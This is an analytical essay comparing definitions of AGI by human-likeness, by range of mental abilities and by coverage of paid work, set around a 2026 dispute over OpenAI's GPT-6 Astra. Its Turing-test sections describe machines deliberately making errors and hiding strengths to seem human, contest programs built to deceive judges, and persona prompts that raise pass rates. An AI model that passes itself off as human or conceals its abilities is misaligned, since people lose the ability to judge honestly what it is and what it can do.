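# Should AGI be defined by human-likeness or by coverage of paid work?

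## What the two kinds of definition say and why the choice matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI with broad ability at roughly human level or above. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about what the term covers. Some definitions compare the AI with a person, either in how it behaves or in which mental abilities it has. Others measure how much of the work people do for pay it could do as well as they can. In September 2026, the disagreement became public over a single product.

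### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Horne in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

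It is hard to say what standard Brockman had in mind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that he linked the start of the era to "computer use", the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. According to an account from The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. That last description sets no standard, and the first two set different ones. Operating software is a skill and adapting to a user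 is a capacity for learning, so a system might have either without the other.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", wording that Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set beside the launch claim. Other reports attributed different definitions to the company. Forlini's required a system to perform all economically valuable work as well as humans or better, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, described systems that are generally smarter than humans. A machine that beat people at 60 per cent of paid work would satisfy the Charter but fall well short of Forlini's version. Constantin's version does not mention work, so it belongs with the definitions that compare the machine with a person.

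Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. He declared "AGI has arrived" in a post on X, which Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. According to Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang pointed to Astra and to the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year; the first rested on the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs for a user. The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, wrote in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

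The reply came from Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. On 16 September the company opened an institute to study AGI's effects on society, with Legg as managing editor (Curi, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026). The next day the Chinese news site iFeng reported what Legg had told the Financial Times (*DeepMind联合创始人警告*, 2026). DeepMind defines AGI as an AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, but Legg judged Astra by OpenAI's standard. He said it was unclear whether Astra met even that, and that in his view it did not. iFeng paraphrased OpenAI's standard as most economically valuable *cognitive* labour, which is narrower than the Charter's test because it leaves out physical work. If Astra fails this version, it is hard to see how it could pass the Charter's.

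All three had a commercial stake, since Brockman's company sells the model, Huang's sells the chips, and Legg works for a competitor. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. This is too hasty a judgment of the concept, because Legg's objection has definite content. Under the Charter's wording, it could be checked by listing paid work and seeing whether Astra outperforms people at more than half of it. But anyone doing this would first have to decide what to put on the list and how to count it.

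### Three meanings of "human-like"

One form of human-likeness is indistinguishability, meaning that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person. It is modeled on the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which the judge looks only at the conversation. As Brockman fairly summarized the reasoning in the Stratechery interview, "intelligent" has no clear meaning, so Turing replaced the question with an operational one, whether a human can tell the difference between talking to the machine and talking to another human. Turing's paper also suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, as a way of getting a machine through the test.

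"Human-like" may instead mean having the same range of mental abilities as a person. Machines and people are then compared by their cognitive profiles, meaning their levels of memory, reasoning, perception and so on, each measured separately. DeepMind's definition is of this kind and does not require the machine to pass for a human. A chatbot might convince a judge that it is human during a ten-minute conversation but have a gap in its profile because it remembers nothing of the conversation the next day. A judge might still recognize a machine without such gaps because it answers too fast.

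Being indistinguishable from a person could also mean sharing human limits, such as getting tired, forgetting, being slow at arithmetic and attending to one thing at a time. Few would list these among the aims of AI research, but a judge who knows what people cannot do will look for a machine that does it. Franzen described Astra as moving through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, but Brockman told reporters, in Forlini's account, that it often does so "at superhuman speed". Employers would welcome that speed, though a judge watching the screen would take it as proof that no person was at the keyboard.

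Thephrase "human level" combines two questions that Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*: how general a system is and how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general even though they were barely articulate, since a user could ask them for almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges AGI almost entirely by generality and holds that it arrived with language; he and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Someone who also requires a high level in every ability will disagree, especially if the system has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others, and so has no single level to compare with the human one.

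### Task coverage and the terms that go with it

Economic definitions of AGI measure task coverage rather than resemblance to a person's mind or manner. Task coverage is the share of economically valuable tasks that AI can do at least as well as people, under a stated way of counting. A task here is a piece of work with a result that someone can assess, such as reconciling a month's invoices or changing a dressing. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one worker does for pay. The distinction matters because coverage of tasks does not translate simply into coverage of occupations. An AI that could do nine tenths of the tasks in every job would have 90 per cent task coverage, but it could not do any job from end to end.

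The way of counting matters just as much. Suppose an office pays for three kinds of work each week: 60 hours of drafting letters at $20 an hour, 20 hours of auditing at $100, and 20 hours of repairs at $40. An AI learns to draft letters as well as the staff and can do nothing else. It covers one task in three. By hours worked it covers 60 per cent. By pay it covers $1,200 out of $4,000, or 30 per cent. On the Charter's word "most", the machine passes if one counts hours and fails on the other two counts, although its abilities are the same throughout. ("Outperform" is a stricter demand again than "at least as well".)

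Nobody can watch a model do every paid task, so developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with rules for scoring the answers. OpenAI published high scores for Astra on many benchmarks, but outside researchers soon questioned what those scores showed about general intelligence, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026). The AGI Society holds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The older proposals it collected include tests for both kinds of definition, such as Turing's imitation game and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which is based on human jobs.

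What people use AI for (adoption) can trail what it could do if they used it (capability) by years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in an August 2026 interview that Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarised in Chinese. He had expected the software industry to change quickly after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Even with OpenAI's own coding agent at hand, he said, he still clicked through email, copied and pasted, and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years.

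Some definitions of AGI measure adoption, though they look like measures of ability. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions two. One is $100 billion in profits, which it traces to a press report about Microsoft and OpenAI. The other is world economic growth of 10 per cent, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A machine could have every ability in the human range and produce neither if customers were slow to buy it or regulators kept it out of most workplaces. Task coverage, as a measure of capability, does not depend on how quickly customers buy the machine or where regulators allow it.

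### Where the term came from

The earliest definition that METR cites combines the two kinds. Mark Gubrud offered it in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. It describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and reason with general knowledge, which compares them with a mind. It also describes them as "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which compares them with labour. Including both comparisons made sense because Gubrud was writing about security.

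Researchers adopted the term for a different reason. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some AI researchers disliked how narrow the field had become in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue. They wanted to return to the older aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in those years risked being taken for "a nutcase". In the early 2000s Legg, Goertzel and their circle began using "AGI" as the name for their goal. It distinguished them from colleagues who worked on single problems, and not everyone welcomed that. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at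 the Hertie School, remembers the term as a pejorative for everyone else's work, some of which later helped to advance machine intelligence.

According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI have since gradually dropped physical tasks, as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's working definition, the automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, reflects that change, while Gubrud's still includes industrial operations.

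### What people use a definition for

A forecaster needs a definition that settles whether AGI exists on a given date. Legg, according to iFeng, still gives a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. To score that forecast, somebody will have to decide whether any system in 2028 qualifies. Nobody could score a forecast that used the term as Brockman does. He said in the Stratechery interview that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after, so the question of when AGI arrived would have at least three defensible answers.

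A research goal can be much looser, because it is meant to steer effort. The group around Goertzel and Legg needed a direction that chess programs did not offer, and "broadly capable, like a person" gave them one without setting a threshold. Altman spoke of AGI in a similar way in 2024, when he said it no longer seemed to him "like a moment in time". That attitude is reasonable for someone running a laboratory but would be useless in a contract.

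OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, though Brockman pointed out at the Astra briefing that the term no longer had that role. A figure like $100 billion in profits is attractive in a contract because an accountant or a court can verify it. But it is a poor description of general intelligence. A company might reach it with one very popular narrow product, or miss it by charging too little for a machine that could do any job.

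Legislators have a harder problem, since a developer must be able to tell whether a law applies before breaking it. Mitchell warns that varying definitions of AGI could change how policies apply, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, calls a regulation that fits all of them "simply impossible". Legislators would also have to define what counts as one system. Days after the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. The AGI Society noted that a stronger internal model had produced the work and that Astra had only formalised and verified the result. That work might bring OpenAI under a law that assessed a company's combined abilities, but it would not count towards Astra if the law assessed each model separately.

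One definition need not serve all these purposes. A laboratory can aim at the full range of human abilities while its investors write a profit figure into an agreement and a forecaster asks about the share of paid tasks. They contradict one another only if each assumes that the others mean the same thing by "AGI".

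## The view that AGI should be indistinguishable from a person

### Turing's imitation game

Indistinguishability is the oldest of these standards. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He argued that settling the original question by the ordinary use of its words would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

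In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y. He has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help him. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), read this literally, as a machine competing with a woman at seeming to be a woman. Most later researchers have had the interrogator look for the human instead. Turing partly supports this reading, since he later restates the game with a man in the woman's place.

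Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that their physical traits don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Some later writers have treated that figure as a pass mark, though he offered it only as a prediction.

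Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. Passing is therefore sufficient for what he wanted to show, but not necessary. Defining AGI as indistinguishability from a person goes further than he did, because a definition also has to exclude the machines that fail.

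### The wrong sum

One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. A tired clerk might make the same mistake by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds column.

Turing does not comment on the error where it occurs, but later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The half-minute pause serves the same purpose.

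A machine that immediately gave the correct answer, 105721, would be better at addition but worse at the imitation game. This did not matter for Turing's argument, because he drew no conclusion from a machine's failure. A definition of AGI based on the game would be awkward, because developers would have to add a fault to a working system before it qualified.

### The case for open conversation

The best argument for the test is that a conversation doesn't need a preset list of skills or problems. Most other measures of general ability start from such a list, which somebody has to choose and developers can then train their systems for. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe current benchmarks as mostly narrow and static, which leaves open whether a high score reflects reasoning or memorised answers. Turing thought that questions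 and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

Follow-up questions make Turing's test hard to prepare for. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks a sonnet writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and asks whether Mr Pickwick would mind the comparison. A machine might have a stored answer to the first question, but it is unlikely to have one for every direction the conversation could take. Turing compared this to an oral examination, used to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot fashion.

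The argument is more persuasive if the test lasts for hours and the judges are experts. A physician could talk through a difficult case, and a programmer could send broken code. Another judge could teach the machine an invented card game and check two hours later whether it still knew the rules. Any of them might find a gap that the test's designers had not anticipated. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) makes a similar case for a test with longer sessions, experienced judges, internet access, images and programming tasks. It argues that a machine that remained indistinguishable from a person throughout would have given robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world.

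All this depends on judges who use their freedom to ask about anything. The experiments show what people ask when they have it.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen first circulated their results in 2025 and published the final version in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI, and had five minutes to decide which chat was with the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

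Three of the four AI witnesses were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the AI for the human, and a rate of 50 per cent means interrogators did no better than guessing.

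| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and both supplied background such as recent news. The "persona" version added instructions to reply as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. These instructions shaped the model's style without adding to its reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would.

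With those instructions, GPT-4.5's win rate doubled from 36 to 73 per cent, though the underlying model was the same. If AGI were defined as passing this test, whether GPT-4.5 qualified would depend on its prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that a developer could train the model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a fair defence of their claim that the models passed, but it does not make the win rate a measure of general ability. The lower win rate may still reflect a real weakness, since the model had been told its goal but had not worked out how to reach it. Bergen described this as a lack of ability "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

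Few interrogators asked the searching questions that the case for the test relies on. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who typed nonsense or tried well-known tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions identified witnesses most accurately, but few did either. A witness's ignorance was one of the better signs that it was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as measuring humanlikeness, and their data support this.

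"Indistinguishable" is a slightly odd word for GPT-4.5's result, since interrogators who pick the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time are responding to some difference. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never be able to score above 50 per cent, and that such a score is a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen instead explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and some real people fit that idea less well than a practised imitation does.

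### Longer tests and other judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 Prolific participants in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt, compared with 56 per cent for LLaMa and 17 per cent for ELIZA. Lay interrogators therefore still could not pick out the human when they had three times as long. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of length when people compared real group discussions with generated ones. Its participants identified the human discussion 61 per cent of the time.

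Other changes to the rules may matter more. Rahimov and colleagues compared a two-minute chat with a single partner against a five-minute test that had two chats side by side, a quiz to screen out inattentive participants, and a bonus for a correct answer. When the model had a persona prompt, correct identifications rose from 44 per cent in the shorter test to 71 per cent in the longer one. But the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which was very small even for 2025, and each version had only about 30 to 40 participants. Because so many rules changed at once, the results don't show which change made the difference. Rahimov and colleagues also describe two earlier three-party tests with stricter conditions. In one, interrogators with unlimited time identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97 per cent of cases. In the other, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations of about seven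 minutes. Those are older models, and they may have had weaker prompts.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a machine passed a Turing test in Finnish, which has far fewer speakers than English. Thirty-six people completed the experiment, in which judges saw the human's and the machine's answers together and had to ask at least three rounds of questions. Speech has been harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues answered correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

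The strongest evidence against a single pass mark is that the result depends on the judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. People had been right 55 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector based on statistical patterns in text, 89 per cent. The persona fooled Claude much as it had fooled people, cutting its accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent, but GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The best judges were newer than the models they caught and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against current models. Even so, the same transcripts were indistinguishable from human ones to one judge and fairly easy for another to spot. In the speech study, people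 did better than the nine AI judges, which averaged only 45 per cent.

None of these experiments is the test that the argument for open conversation requires. Jones and Bergen leave to future work tests that last an hour or more and tests judged by experts in AI or psychology. Some forecasting questions about AGI include a long test of this kind among their conditions. It would be much harder than any test in the table, and passing it would mean much more.

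### French's seagulls

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but objected that other intelligent things could fail it. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there, unable to define flight, decide to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes certainly flies, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail, and the philosophers learn nothing about flight in general.

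To show how narrow Turing's test is, French devised "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. The interrogator first polls a group of people from the same culture, asking them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and dry leaves as hiding places. The next day she puts the same questions to both witnesses and judges that the human is the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. "Flugblogs" sounds terrible because it calls up "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" benefits from "snugly" and "cuddly". French argued that only a being that had lived a human life would have all these associations in the right strengths. He also argued that the rules could not ban such questions, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or analogies draw on the same associations. In *Peeking behind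 the screen* he still held that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person could pass.

This prediction was wrong about ordinary judges. French assumed that a machine would have to acquire the associations by living or receive them from a programmer, but language models get many of them from text by people who have had experiences such as falling off a bicycle or hiding in leaves. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective at identifying machines, and they suspect that training text makes the answers easy to imitate. However, their interrogators did not have answers from a prior poll of people to compare against, so French's own procedure might still detect a model that passes as human in small talk.

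His complaint about narrowness has held up better than his prediction. GPTZero succeeded by using patterns in word choice that have no obvious connection to what a system can do. If a judge can always find such a pattern, even a machine that could do everything a person can will fail a sufficiently strict test.

### Hayes and Ford on flight

Hayes and Ford used the history of flight to argue against the Turing test as a research goal. Inventors spent centuries trying to build artificial birds with feathers and flapping wings, which made sense while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and worked on separate problems, such as lift, lateral stability and the ratio of power to weight. The Wright brothers solved these one at a time with devices that no bird has. Aeroplanes can now fly at Mach 3, although they still cannot land on a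 branch. Hayes and Ford compared making a capable computer pass for a person to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They thought the most useful programs were often valuable because they were unlike people.

Hayes and Ford also objected to the design of the experiment. A pass means that the judge failed to detect a difference, which might be because there was none or because the judge asked the wrong questions. The standard also changes as judges learn. At the Loebner competition, an annual Turing-test contest, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford concluded that researchers would have to build "an artificial con artist" to win, because the rules reward deception. One winning program mistyped words on purpose and then backspaced to correct them at human speed.

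Hayes and Ford's further complaint, that the test allows no partial success, is weaker because win rates form a scale. Jones and Bergen also partly answer the objection that a pass only means interrogators detected no difference. Their interrogators reliably spotted ELIZA, so they could notice a difference. But Hager and colleagues' detector then found differences that those interrogators had missed, much as Hayes and Ford would have expected.

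A more recent objection is that language models only predict the most obvious next words. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, who thinks this has made the test irrelevant. The objection is weak by itself. Turing expressly allowed machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated, and he was asking what they could do. If predicting words is too shallow a method, there should be questions that expose it, and the objector needs to name some.

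### What a stricter test would fix

Defenders of the test answer much of this by proposing a stricter one. Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party format already makes simple tricks less effective, because a machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window, and typing errors alone will not achieve that. Expert judges with several hours and a reason to care would catch more of these tricks. A stricter test does answer the objection that passing is too easy. Using slang would not be enough to get a system through an afternoon of being tested on medicine, programming and an unfamiliar card game, and a system that passed would have shown a great deal of general ability.

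Making the judge stricter does not answer French's seagull example or the comparison with flight, because a stricter judge is also better at noticing strengths. Suppose a machine can do everything an educated person can, but adds without error and reads a contract in two seconds. An expert would identify it by asking for one long multiplication. To pass, the machine would have to hide its strengths, as Turing's machine did by giving a wrong sum. Turing could accept this because he treated failure as inconclusive. Indistinguishability is a poor definition of AGI because failure would then mean that the machine was not AGI, even though passing a long expert test would be excellent evidence that it was.

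The judges could ignore speed, style and excess knowledge, and count only what the machine fails to do. They would then not need a human to compare the machine with. Turing also described this version, an oral examination, which he called the game "with the player B omitted". It keeps the open questioning that makes the test attractive but doesn't require the machine to resemble a person. However, the examiners would need some account of the abilities a general intelligence should have in order to decide which failures count against it.

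## The view that AGI should match the range of human mental abilities

On this view, a machine is an AGI if it reaches the human level in every mental ability that makes up general intelligence. A list of those abilities can start with what psychologists have learned from more than a century of testing people, the only generally intelligent things anyone knows of.

Psychologists began listing mental abilities to describe people, long before companies sold AI models, so no developer could shape the lists around its own system's strengths. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* adds a practical reason for setting the bar at the human level. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive. An AI that can do almost everything a person can might act independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy.

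French's islanders reasoned similarly, since seagulls were the only flying animals they knew. A single example can show that certain abilities are enough for general intelligence, but not that all of them are necessary. The usual reply is to match what people can do and ignore how they do it. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make this the first of their six principles for a definition, and conclude that an AGI need not think or understand as people do. On the island, that would mean checking whether a thing can take off, turn and land, whatever it looks like on radar. This is a much better test of flight, though an islander might still require an ability that flight doesn't need, such as landing on a branch.

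### Ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a score. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is known for his scepticism about language models.

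Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering word lists are usually good at remembering stories too, psychologists infer that both tests draw on a common ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction within each broad one. Since about 2000, almost all major clinical intelligence tests have followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

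Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each 10 per cent of the total, divided among narrower abilities. For reasoning, deduction is worth two points, induction four, theory of mind two, and planning and adaptation one each. Theory of mind means working out what someone else knows or believes. In one item, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Adaptation means discovering an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

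| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

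Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model could store new memories. The tasks that test this include naming a person the system met yesterday, summarising the end of a novel draft it read yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard its user explained earlier in the week. Both models lost four points on retrieval for making things up. One sample retrieval question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought a campaign there.

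Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone test a system and award the points. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving a task, and they recommend rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained its model on them. This approach makes the definition harder to game, although two graders might give the same model different totals.

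Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra and the other models of 2026 have no official total. Early in 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if developers gave it software for carrying out long tasks, but he doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. The 57 per cent figure describes a model from 2025, so it is not a measure of current AI.

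### What the total can hide

Because the weights are equal, a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and compare it to amnesia. Such a system could pass a medical exam but would not remember its patients from one day to the next. A system that got nine points out of ten in every ability would also score 90 per cent, but it would be far more useful as a colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

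Neither system would be an AGI, since the definition requires 100 per cent, but readers could mistake a score of 90 per cent for being nine tenths of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which suggests using the lowest ability score as the overall score. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the score wouldn't show the large improvement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable.

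A score of 100 per cent may be good evidence of human-level breadth, but it is too strict as a condition for general intelligence. It requires mastery of everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short. A person blind from birth would lose most or all of the points for visual processing, and further points for visual working memory, without being any less generally intelligent.

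Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition from economic ones. They measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. A machine could match a well-educated adult and still lack specialised knowledge that many employers pay for, because no single adult knows how to do every job. They also reject profit as a sign of generality, since the iPhone is profitable without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

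### Which people the machine has to match

"Human level" means little until someone specifies which humans. Google DeepMind's researchers have answered this in more than one way.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The list has no separate heading for mathematics. It also omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it as well.

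Under their protocol, evaluators first test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each and would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

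Burnell and colleagues published no scores for real systems because they consider existing tests inadequate. Tests are most lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

Morris and colleagues had chosen a more demanding comparison in 2023, measuring a system only against adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English writing, for example, against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI must reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these levels is "Emerging AGI", which performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat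 better. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals there, despite their competence at short essays and simple programming. A September 2025 revision still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Burnell and colleagues include medical and legal knowledge under memory, but most adults with a secondary education know little medicine. A machine could know more of it than 99 per cent of them and still know less than an ordinary doctor. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers do not hire at random. This makes sense for judging whom a machine could replace, but it brings the definition close to an economic one. The earlier framework by Morris and colleagues also does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people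 have gaps too.

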